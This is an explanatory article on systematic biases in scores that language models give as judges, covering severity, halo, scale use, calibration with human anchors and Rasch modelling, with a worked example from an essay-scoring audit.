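# Systematic biases in the ratings that language models give to texts

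## How a language model rates a text, and what counts as bias

Companies and researchers now use large language models to score texts such as school essays, news summaries, stories and other models' answers. This practice is commonly called LLM-as-a-judge, and a *judge* here means a language model in that role. People use the scores to grade students, rank AI systems and train new ones.

Language models' scores contain regular patterns that do not come from the texts. A model can score everything lower than another model does (severity), let its general impression of a text affect the scores it gives for separate qualities (halo), or rate its own writing above equally good writing by others (self-preference). Calling such a pattern a bias requires some idea of what the score should have been, which is hard to determine.

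### One rating from start to finish

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The rubric, the written instructions that define what to score and on what scale, follows the exam's official one and names five dimensions, or qualities that are scored separately. Each dimension gets one of six scores (0, 40, 80 and so on up to 200), so an essay's total ranges from 0 to 1000. A program put the rubric and one essay into a prompt, sent it to the model, and received the scores as a short piece of structured text. Sometimes a model returned a score that the scale does not allow. A fixed rule then changed it to the nearest allowed score, or the lower one if two were equally near, so 100 became 80.

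Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the procedure as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text, $C$ the rest of the prompt, $\oplus$ the joining of the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ the evaluation that comes out. The $P$ stands for probability. A judge produces a score in the same way as it produces any other text: it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the pick. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token; Sunkavalli used 0.7, a typical setting in practice. Nothing in this procedure makes a 160 from one model mean the same as a 160 from another.

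Setups differ in how many dimensions the model rates in one call. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) had GPT-4o return scores from 1 to 5 on six criteria at once. *MATO* (2026) uses a separate call for each dimension, with a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means, an instruction to consider only that criterion, and a request for a brief justification before the score. A language model generates text in order, so in a single call the score for the second dimension can depend on the score for the first. Separate calls prevent this, but the model still reads the whole text each time, and a general impression can still affect every score. In an exploratory test, Sunkavalli found that separate calls roughly halved the halo statistic but required five calls per essay.

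A judge can also compare two texts and choose the better one. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely on these pairwise choices than on scores. But pairwise choices cannot reveal how severe a judge is, because a judge that took 100 points off both texts would still choose the same one. Most of what follows concerns scores.

### Random and systematic error

A judge may give the same essay different scores on two runs. This variation is random error, which raises some scores and lowers others, so averaging over runs removes it. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't reduce it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to a measurement's reliability, meaning whether it gives the same result when repeated, and systematic error to its validity, meaning whether it captures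 what it is meant to measure.

Measuring the size of these errors requires the variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in points on the rating scale. Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by $\sqrt{k}$.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports on two judges and 29 questions, with 50 repeated scorings. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeats of the same question made up the other 44.7%. The repeats had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of ±1.2 points; averaging nine runs would reduce that to ±0.4. The 44.7% share is large partly because the questions differed little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.67 points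 by the same figures. The same noise would be a smaller share of the variance in a more varied set of texts. The paper also treats the 55.3% as genuine differences in quality, which is too strong a conclusion. If a judge undervalues one answer in the same way all 50 times, that error is also part of the variance between questions.

Sunkavalli's results show how little repeated runs can improve a rating. At temperature 0.7, nine of the twelve judges passed a conventional threshold for consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. The temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the remaining noise, depending on the judge. To measure accuracy, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people, and compared the judges' typical error with the typical gap between those two people's scores. The best judge's error was smaller than that gap on one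 set and larger on the other three.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what varies between repetitions. Running the same prompt a hundred times can't show the effect of its wording, because the wording never changes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about its own experiment, noting that anyone who deploys a judge commits to one phrasing of the instruction and to whatever error comes with it. That error might average out over many phrasings, but it is systematic for someone who uses only one.

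### Bias relative to what?

Suppose a judge gives an essay 480 out of 1000. The number alone cannot show a bias; one has to set something beside it.

Most studies use a reference score, usually from people. With one, a researcher can say that a judge marks 100 points below the human scorers on average, which matters a great deal if the pass mark is 500. But the judge is not necessarily wrong where the two differ, because people also make mistakes. In *Rating the Ratings*, a review of research on human raters, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) noted that some definitions of leniency rely on a true level of performance that nobody can observe. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the two trained raters' scores had a correlation of .62 to .77, depending on the set. The Brazilian reference scores came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who gave them, so Sunkavalli uses them to fix a zero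 point and does not treat them as the truth.

The human annotators may also have done a different task from the model. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a popular collection of summaries whose annotators saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5. Later studies compared models' scores with these human scores, but showed the models summaries singly or in pairs and used scales such as 1–3 or 1–100. Of three such studies that Chehbouni and colleagues checked, only one gave the model the annotators' definition of fluency. A difference between the model's scores and the human scores in such a study could come from the model, the annotators or the change of task.

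A panel of other judges can replace people as the reference point. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used three judges to score the same outputs. On faithfulness, Mistral-Large-3 gave a mean of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. Across the benchmark's metrics, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation over ten runs of one judge, so chance does not explain the gap. This is good evidence that the judges differ, but it doesn't show which of them is right. That may not matter for comparing judges with one another. When Sunkavalli replaced the human zero point with the centre of the panel, the order of the judges from harsh to mild and the distance between the extremes did not change.

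Averaging a panel's judgments does not remove an error that its members share. Wells illustrated this more than a century ago in *A Statistical Study of Literary Merit*. If a group of people put a series of weights in order by feel, their errors largely cancel, and the average order comes out close to the true one. But cold objects feel heavier, so if some of the weights are heated and others cooled for everyone except one person, the average order will be wrong. The person who held the weights at equal temperature may then be the farthest from the average, and measuring accuracy by closeness to the average would rank the best judge last.

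In the same example, one can avoid the problem by changing the temperature and keeping the weight the same. For a text, this means altering a feature that ought not to matter, scoring both versions, and taking the difference. This experiment needs no reference score or panel, and it shows whether the feature changes that judge's scores. It doesn't show whether the overall level is right, since both scores could be 100 points too low. It also tests only the altered feature, and it depends on the alteration being irrelevant. For example, padding a text to test for a preference for length also makes the text wordier, and a good judge should perhaps score it lower for that. Self-preference is especially hard to test this way, because one can change the name on a text but cannot change who wrote it without changing the words.

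### A score as a sum

A simple model splits each score into parts. In the invented table below, two judges score three texts on two dimensions, from 1 to 10.

| Text | Judge 1, coherence | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 2, coherence | Judge 2, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For text $t$, dimension $d$ and judge $j$, the model is

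$$X_{tdj} = \mu + T_t + D_d + J_j + (TD)_{td} + (TJ)_{tj} + (DJ)_{dj} + e_{tdj}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the scores, and $T$, $D$ and $J$ say how far each text, dimension and judge lies from it on average. The terms in brackets are interactions, departures that belong to one particular combination. The residual $e$ is what remains after subtracting everything else. Take the lowest score in the table, the 1 that judge 2 gives text B for accuracy:

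| Term | Where it comes from | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall mean | All twelve scores | 6 |
| Text B | Its scores average 6 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Accuracy scores average 5 | −1 |
| Judge 2 | Its scores average 5 | −1 |
| Text B with accuracy | Average 4, where the terms above predict 5 | −1 |
| Text B with judge 2 | Average 4, where the terms above predict 5 | −1 |
| Accuracy with judge 2 | Average 4, as predicted | 0 |
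| Residual | The terms add up to 2, the score is 1 | −1 |

Judge 2's general severity explains only part of this very low score. Another part comes from a judge-by-text interaction, meaning that judge 2 rates text B lower than its general severity predicts. Across the whole table, differences between texts account for 40% of the variance, differences between judges for 15% and differences between dimensions for 15%. The text-by-dimension interaction, the judge-by-text interaction and the residual account for 10% each.

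All of these terms are relative to this panel. Judge 2 scores one point below the two judges' mean, but if human reference scores averaged 5, judge 2 would match them and judge 1 would be two points too lenient. The text terms have the same limitation, since text A's +2 for quality includes any error that both judges make about it.

Correlation measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. Judge 1's scores for the three texts, averaged over dimensions, are 8, 8 and 5, and judge 2's are 8, 4 and 3, which gives a correlation of 0.65. Adding two points to every score from judge 2 removes the severity gap but leaves the correlation at 0.65.

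Sunkavalli found proportions fairly close to the invented ones in real data. For total scores on the Brazilian essays, differences between essays on the same topic made up 56.7% of the variance, judges 16.7%, judge-by-essay interaction 14.3% and repeated runs 7.8%. Essay topics accounted for the small remainder. An ordinary batch of essays could give different shares, because Sunkavalli deliberately spread the sample over the range of human scores. The judge-by-essay interaction can be separated from the variation between runs only if each judge scores each essay more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies a similar calculation to the scoring of AI systems, used three runs per combination for this reason, since a single run would combine noise and the highest-order interaction in one term.

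### Where the vocabulary comes from

Nearly all of these ideas come from research on human raters. Wells asked a group of people, mostly graduate students of English at Columbia University, to rank ten American authors for general merit and then for ten qualities such as charm and clearness. He suspected that an author's general standing affected the rankings for the qualities. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, later found this pattern in a 1915 study of employees at two industrial corporations. Ratings of intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were "very highly correlated and very evenly correlated", and he concluded that a general feeling about the person affected them all. Monroe (1923), in *The Constant and Variable Errors of Educational Measurements*, applied the distinction between systematic and random error to school testing.

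By 1980 the field had many terms but no agreed way to measure what they described. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four different statistics for halo and three for leniency or severity. They also described their own study, in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. The first form did better on one halo statistic, the second did better on two, and there was no difference on the fourth.

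Language models came into use as raters much later. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes the development from G-Eval, a 2023 method that gave a judge explicit criteria, to LLM-Rubric in 2024, which combined a judge's scores on separate dimensions to predict the ratings of individual people. Studies such as Sunkavalli's then applied the older statistics for severity and halo to language models. They could also use a complete grid, in which every rater scores every case on every dimension. Saal and colleagues considered this design ideal but seldom feasible with human raters outside the laboratory. Sunkavalli filled such a grid three times for the Brazilian essays, and all the model calls in the study, more than 110,000, cost about $460.

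## Severity and use of the scale

The usual measure of a judge's severity is the average of its score minus the reference score, so −100 means the judge scores 100 points lower than the reference on average. Judges also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Two judges can both average 6 out of 10 while one uses the whole scale and the other gives almost every text a 5, 6 or 7.

### What correlation leaves out

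Most studies validate a judge by correlating its scores with human scores. To compute a correlation, one re-expresses each score as a distance from the mean of its own list, in units of that list's standard deviation. This step discards both the level and the spread of the scores. For judge scores $X$, human scores $Y$, and any constants $a>0$ and $b$,

$$r(aX+b,\;Y)=r(X,Y)$$

Halving the distance of every essay's score from the average doesn't change a judge's correlation, and neither does uniform severity. Rank correlations also stay the same, because the order of the essays doesn't change.

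Research on essay scoring often reports quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) as well. QWK squares the differences between judge and human, then compares their average with what random pairing of the two lists would give. It works out to

$$\text{QWK}=\frac{2\,s_{XY}}{s_X^2+s_Y^2+(m_X-m_Y)^2}$$

where $s_{XY}$ is the covariance (the correlation times the two standard deviations), $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the variances, and $m_X$ and $m_Y$ the means. A gap between the means makes the denominator larger, so severity does lower QWK. But a low QWK doesn't tell you why it is low. Suppose both lists have a standard deviation of 1. A judge with a correlation of .5 that scores one standard deviation too low gets a QWK of 1/3. A judge with exactly the right average and a correlation of 1/3 gets the same.

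### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989 for human raters, measures severity on the same scale as the quality of the texts. A facet is anything that pushes scores up or down, such as the rater or the dimension. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version for scores from 1 to 5:

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)}=\theta_t-\rho_j-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

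The left side compares the probability of a score with the probability of the next score down, for example a 4 against a 3. Their ratio is the odds, and the logarithm of the odds has a unit called the logit. On the right side:

- $\theta_t$ is the quality of text $t$. A higher value makes the higher score more likely at every step of the scale.
- $\rho_j$ is the severity of judge $j$. It has a minus sign because a severe judge is less likely to give the higher score.
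- $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of dimension $d$. If good scores for relevance are harder to get than good scores for fluency, relevance has the larger value.
- $\tau_c$ is the threshold between score $c$ and score $c+1$. The step from 4 to 5 may demand more than the step from 2 to 3.

If a judge is equally likely to give a text a 3 or a 4, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1, and their logarithm is 0. For a judge that is one logit more severe, the logarithm is −1, so the odds are $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. If the more severe judge gives the text either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 0.37/1.37, or about 27%.

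The extra logit applies to every step of the scale. The next table uses a text of average quality and invented thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

| Judge | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average severity | 5.4% | 24.4% | 40.3% | 24.4% | 5.4% | 3.0 |
| One logit more severe | 25.7% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 2.1 |

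The severe judge scores this text 0.9 points lower. For an excellent text, three logits above average, the severe judge's average score is only 0.3 points lower (4.5 instead of 4.8), because both judges' scores are close to the top of the scale. So the same severity in logits can lower scores by different numbers of points.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* that the model assumes all raters are equally consistent, all dimensions separate strong texts from weak ones equally well, and each rater is equally severe on every text. Their own model relaxes these assumptions. It multiplies the right side of the equation by a slope that depends on the rater and the dimension, so some raters can respond more strongly to quality than others. It also lets a rater be harsher on one text than on another, which corresponds to the judge-by-text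 interaction. These additions mean that many more quantities have to be estimated.

### The August 2026 essay audit

The largest set of evidence on severity here comes from Sunkavalli, who had twelve judges score 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are in Portuguese, cover eight topics and come from a public collection of 6,577. The other 1,400 are in English, with 350 from each of four sets in the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 collection from the Hewlett Foundation. The judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, and ranged from cheap to expensive. Only eleven scored the English essays, because the provider withdrew access to one model partway through.

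Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means writing down the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. This makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives a striking result. However, the public copy of the plan went online only after data collection had finished, so the evidence that the plan came first is mostly Sunkavalli's own records. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, though the scores and analysis code are public.

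On the Portuguese essays, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 below, a spread of 219 points on the 0–1000 scale. Resampling the essays gave a 95% interval of 212 to 226, so the spread hardly depends on which essays happened to be in the sample. Over five dimensions it comes to 44 points each, which is more than one full step of the rubric. All twelve correlations with the human scores fell between .47 and .56. Seven of the judges show how little the two measures have to do with each other:

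| Judge | Average difference from reference | Correlation | QWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation of the twelve models and Amazon's Nova Lite has the lowest, yet they are almost equally severe. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation but differ by 149 points in severity. QWK reflects severity somewhat better than correlation does, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 have the same QWK and still differ by 71 points.

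These are differences in raw points, so they don't depend on the Rasch model, which fits these data badly. Infit, a statistic that compares the size of the residuals with what the model predicts, should be near 1, and a conventional acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5. Sunkavalli found values from 0.11 to 0.78. Values this low mean that the scores are more predictable than the model allows, apparently because the five scores for an essay move together (a halo effect). The model treats those scores as separate evidence when they partly repeat one another. Sunkavalli therefore uses the model only as a description, and confirmed that the raw averages put the judges in the same order from harsh to mild.

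### How far apart are trained people?

Two trained raters scored every English essay, so we can compare the gap between judges with the gap between people. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of the set's score range.

| English set | Harshest judge against humans | Mildest judge against humans | Gap between the two people | Ratio of standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
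| 1 | −42.3 | −9.3 | 0.7 | 14.6 |
| 2 | −26.7 | −4.4 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| 7 | −38.9 | −23.9 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 8 | −24.5 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

The averages of the eleven judges spread over 15% to 33% of the range, against about 1% for the two people. Eleven raters will usually spread more widely than two, even if all of them vary equally, so the last column divides the standard deviation of the judges' averages by the standard deviation that the gap between the two people implies. By this measure, the judges still vary 8 to 15 times as much as the people.

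The exact ratios deserve little weight, since each rests on a single human gap. The comparison also favours the people, who were trained for the task, while each model got only a short guide that Sunkavalli distilled from the official scoring materials. A fairer conclusion is that models judging without calibration differ far more than people with it. Still, many users deploy judges without calibration. Every judge scored below the humans on every set, so averaging the panel would not have raised its scores to the human level.

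The same judges ranked the English essays fairly well. Their best correlation with one of the human raters ranged from .51 to .69 across sets, and on set 8 it was higher than the correlation between the two human raters. Someone who looked only at these correlations might conclude that a judge could replace a human rater.

### Does severity change which judge looks best?

A leaderboard ranks judges by their agreement with people. If QWK penalises severity, a harsh judge that orders essays well might rank too low, and correcting its severity might move it up. Sunkavalli tested this in the Portuguese data, using a random half of the essays to estimate how far each judge was off on each dimension. Sunkavalli then subtracted those offsets from the scores in the other half, rounded the results to allowed scores, and compared the QWK rankings before and after the correction.

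Correcting for severity reversed the order of 16 of the 66 pairs of judges. The largest reversal was .029 in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Sunkavalli then repeatedly shuffled the corrections among the judges and recorded the largest reversal each time. It was below .107 in 95% of the shuffles, so the observed reversals are well within the range that arbitrary corrections produce.

This null result does not rule out small reversals, because the test could only detect reversals above about .11. The top five judges in that half of the data were all within .031 of one another, so the test could have missed a real reversal among them. The result does mean that there is no evidence of large reversals, and that small differences on such a leaderboard are mostly noise.

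### How many human scores does calibration need?

If a judge scores 150 points too low on average, one can add 150 points to its scores. The correction is estimated from the judge's average difference from human scores on a few essays, called anchors. Sunkavalli tried this calibration on the Portuguese essays, in an analysis that was not pre-registered. Without calibration, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical distance from the human score that counts large errors more heavily, was 191 points, averaged over the judges. It fell to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

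The gains level off quickly for a simple reason. Suppose that, once its offset is gone, a judge's error on single essays has a standard deviation $s$. The estimate of the offset from $n$ anchors then has an error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the total error on a new essay is

$$\sqrt{s^2+\frac{s^2}{n}}=s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 159.5 points, this gives 167, 162 and 160, the three values Sunkavalli found. Ten anchors remove about three quarters of the error that any number of anchors could remove. The remaining 160 points consist of disagreements about particular essays, which no constant can correct.

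By the same arithmetic, correcting a model's ratings with only a few anchors can increase the error if the model's offset is small. Sonnet 4.6 had a large offset of 189 points and an RMSE of 243, which ten anchors should reduce to about 160. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had an offset of only 23 points and an RMSE of 165. Estimating its offset from ten anchors would add more error than the correction removed, raising the RMSE to about 171.

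With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%, judged against the human reference. After calibration on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. That is a big improvement, but about a quarter of the essays still get the wrong result. Some of those errors are in the reference itself, whose quality nobody has checked. The first English set gives a cleaner comparison because it uses one trained person as the standard. The other person wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

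### Severity in summaries and hate speech

Two other 2026 studies fit nearly the same Rasch equation to different material. Cong and colleagues studied SummEval, the collection of news summaries, with eight human raters and 17 openly available models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate social media comments for hatefulness on ten questions. A Rasch model has no natural zero, and the two studies set it differently. This choice determines what each study can show about severity.

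Cong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. Each fit sets the average severity to zero, so the results can't show whether the language models were harsher than the people. Sachdeva and Boudol instead took the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question from earlier human ratings and estimated only the language models' severities and thresholds, which puts the language models and people on one scale. The comparison uses 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

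In that study, a high rating means that a comment is hateful, so a severe rater is one who seldom calls comments hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they flagged comments more readily. In the essay audit, all but one of the judges were more severe than the human reference, meaning that they gave lower scores. In both cases the models mostly judged the writing more negatively than people did, but two kinds of text are too few to establish a general rule.

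A single severity value per model also hides differences between questions. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. On the overall question of whether a comment is hate speech, every model was even more likely to answer yes than its general severity predicts. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models were generally less likely to do so than predicted. After looking at examples, the researchers suggest that models interpret the extreme questions literally but apply the general label broadly. This is a reason to calibrate each dimension of essay scoring separately.

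The summary study is more informative about the residuals, which are the differences between the actual ratings and those predicted from text quality, severity, dimension and thresholds. Cong and colleagues averaged the size of the residuals over the raters for each summary and dimension, and called the result residual hardness. Human and language-model estimates of summary quality correlated at .37, but their residual hardness correlated at only .15. The study used each group's median to divide easy cases from hard ones. On consistency, meaning whether the source article supports the summary, 75% of cases were hard for the language models and 51% for the people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

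Weak models do not seem to explain the low rank correlation for hardness, although some of the 17 had fewer than 2 billion parameters. With only the larger models and the three expert human raters, the correlation for quality rose to .69, but the one for hardness stayed at .09. Some of the weakness must come from noise, because an average of a few residuals is unreliable and therefore correlates poorly with other measures. Noise does not easily explain the opposite patterns for consistency and coherence, though. Two groups of raters can still struggle with different texts after a correction for severity has made them equally strict.

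### Scores that judges favour or avoid

The thresholds in the Rasch model show how a rater uses the scale. They should rise from one step to the next, because a text should have to be better to get a 5 than a 4. If they don't, at least one intermediate score is never the most likely score for any text. For example, on a scale with three scores and thresholds of 1 and −1, a middling text gets the lowest score 42% of the time, the highest 42%, and the middle one 16%, so the scale works almost as if it had two scores.

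Sachdeva and Boudol found well-ordered thresholds for questions such as sentiment and respect, but no consistent order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement statistic with a maximum of 1) of .76 on violence. Models that all skip the middle of the scale in the same way will agree, so agreement doesn't prove that the scale works. Cong and colleagues could not have found this problem in the summaries, because their estimation forces the thresholds into order. People had trouble with some of these questions too. The genocide question in the hate-speech collection had already been reduced to yes or no because the human ratings didn't support five levels.

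A scale with more points does not necessarily produce finer scores, because models may use only some of them. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by having them rate summaries from 1 to 100. In 64,000 ratings, most scores fell between 70 and 100, with peaks at round numbers. Scores of 90 and 95 were far more common than 92, and the models hardly used anything below 60. The paper notes that school grades often ignore that range too. For GPT-4, a scale from 1 to 10 gave the best average agreement with experts, with a rank correlation of .43, compared with .34 for 1 to 5 and .38 for 1 to 100. These models date from 2023, so current models may well favour different numbers.

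Language models also favour particular scores on short scales. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges' scores with human ones on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers, while GPT-4o and a small Mistral model leaned towards 4. The human scores are necessary because giving many 4s is not a bias if most of the answers deserve a 4.

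### Changing the labels or the direction

Changing the labels on a rating scale, or the order in which it lists them, should not affect a judge's ratings if each label keeps an equivalent description, such as "5 = excellent". Li and colleagues tested this with five language models as judges on four sets of answers to user instructions. They replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letter grades or Roman numerals, or listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1. Between 16% and 52% of the scores changed, depending on the judge and dataset. GPT-4o was among the most consistent judges, with 16% to 24% of its scores changing.

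Agreement with human scores barely changed. When the descriptions were in descending order, 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one dataset changed, but its rank correlation with human scores only went from .57 to .58. No format was best for every judge. Adding a sample answer with a score had a larger effect. When the sample had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give that same score to the answer they were rating. A sample with a 5 also changed many scores, but generally improved agreement with human scores. However, this test changes more than a label, because the judge also has an extra answer to compare with.

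Some of these scores might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which in principle should make a judge give the same score each time, but they did not report a second run of the original prompt. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did repeat the original prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, and at temperature 0 their judges gave the same score both times in 64% to 98% of cases. Scores varied for both commercial and locally run models.

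Kim and colleagues reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They subtracted each reversed score from 6 to restore the usual direction, then counted how often the result matched the original score. They subtracted this match rate from the match rate between two ordinary runs. The difference is the disagreement that reversal adds to the judge's normal variation.

| Judge, rating summaries | Two ordinary runs agree | Ordinary and reversed runs agree | Difference |
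| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | .977 | .808 | .169 |
| GPT-5.4 | .862 | .819 | .042 |
| GPT-4o mini | .901 | .652 | .249 |

Reversal disturbs Gemma 4 about four times as much as GPT-5.4, but without the repeated run the two would look equally robust, because GPT-5.4 is less repeatable. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the difference between the reversed and repeated runs was positive in 34 of 35 cases and zero in the other. In 25 cases it exceeded the study's practical threshold of .02 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

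Reversing the scale, so that low numbers mean good, shifts GPT-4o mini's scores consistently. In a check, two reversed runs matched 87% of the time, almost as often as two ordinary runs (90%), while a reversed run and an ordinary run matched 65% of the time. A judge with no bias in ordinary use might make more mistakes on a reversed scale, because high numbers usually mean good in the text that language models learn from. But if those mistakes were random, the two reversed runs should have disagreed much more often. The check doesn't show which direction gives better scores, and the usual one may be fine. Kim and colleagues question the reliability of ordinary scores, but their data support this only in the sense that the scores depend on an arbitrary choice.

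When rating summaries, six of the seven judges were most sensitive to direction for coherence or relevance and least sensitive for consistency, which they can check against the article. Averaging the two directions improved agreement with individual human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, usually by .01 to .02 in rank correlation. This gain is small for twice as many runs, and part of it may come from averaging any two runs, regardless of direction.

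### Compression, or regression to the mean?

A judge compresses the scale if it scores weak texts too high and strong texts too low relative to its general severity. To check for this, one can group texts by human score and compare the judge's scores with the human scores in each group. In the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Even gaps this large don't establish compression, because a judge that doesn't compress the scale could produce the same pattern.

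Even a perfect judge would appear too harsh on essays that humans scored high and too generous on essays they scored low, because human scores contain errors. Suppose that the average essay gets 500 points and that 70% of the variance in a rater's scores reflects real quality, with the rest being random error. Some of the essays this rater scored at 700 are that good, but others were overrated by chance, and the average real quality of the whole group is only 500 + 0.7 × 200 = 640. A perfect judge would give them 640 on average and appear 60 points too harsh. Among the essays scored at 300, more were underrated than overrated, so their average real quality is 360 and the perfect judge appears 60 points too generous. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

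To expose the problem, one can still sort the essays by the first rater's score but compare the judge's scores with a second rater's. The second rater's scores played no part in the sorting, so the first rater's lucky errors don't carry over, and the second rater's average for the same essays is also 640. The table adds a judge that does compress the scale, by halving each essay's distance from 500.

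| Essays that rater 1 scored 700 | Perfect judge, average 640 | Compressing judge, average 570 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge minus rater 1 | −60 | −130 |
| Judge minus rater 2 | 0 | −70 |

The Portuguese essays have no second rater, so Sunkavalli treats the 62 and 216 points as upper bounds and runs the two-rater check on the English sets. The results differ by set. A negative slope means a judge becomes harsher relative to rater 2 as the essays get better.

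| English set | Median slope of the judges | Score range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.72 | 5 points | Compression in all 11 judges |
| 2 | – | – | No compression |
| 7 | −3.28 | 12 points | Compression in all 11 judges |
| 8 | +2.04 | 25 points | The reverse: scores too spread out |

As a control, Sunkavalli made the same comparison between the two people. On sets 1 and 7 their slopes were positive while the judges' were negative, so the sorting itself does not seem to create the negative slopes. Set 8 consists of long narratives, but four sets are too few to tell whether length, genre, rubric or something else reverses the pattern. These analyses were exploratory too.

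The check does not rule out two other explanations. The first is that the two people make similar errors, since the check assumes their errors are independent. If both overrate long essays, for example, a judge that doesn't will seem to mark down the top group. The second is that severity can produce a slope when scores are near the end of the scale. A judge that is harsh throughout can take several points off a strong essay but few off one already near the minimum, so in points it looks harsher on good writing. Separating this effect from compression would require a model with separate thresholds or a separate slope for each judge, but the audit's Rasch model gives all judges the same thresholds.

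A constant offset does not fully correct the scores where the slope is real, because it raises the strong essays too little and the weak ones too much. Linear equating adjusts the spread as well as the average. On the Portuguese essays, with 100 anchors, it brought the error down to 154 points, against 160 for the constant, but that difference is within the variation between draws of anchors. Equipercentile equating, which matches the whole distribution of the judge's scores to the human one, left an error of 178, because 100 essays are too few to estimate a distribution well.

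## What correlated scores across dimensions can mean

A judge that scores an essay on five dimensions usually gives it five similar scores. This may be a halo effect, where one general impression of the essay affects every score. The scores may also be accurate, because students who organise an argument well often write good sentences too. Both can produce the same correlation between two dimensions, as can several other causes.

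### Where a correlation can come from

Psychologists have the same problem when people rate one another's personalities. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025) describe five mechanisms in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, and each has a counterpart in the scoring of texts.

Scores on different dimensions may correlate because the qualities themselves occur together in the texts. The qualities can have a common cause, as when a practised writer produces both better grammar and better structure. One quality can also affect another, as when garbled sentences make an argument hard to follow. Even a perfect judge's scores would correlate for these reasons.

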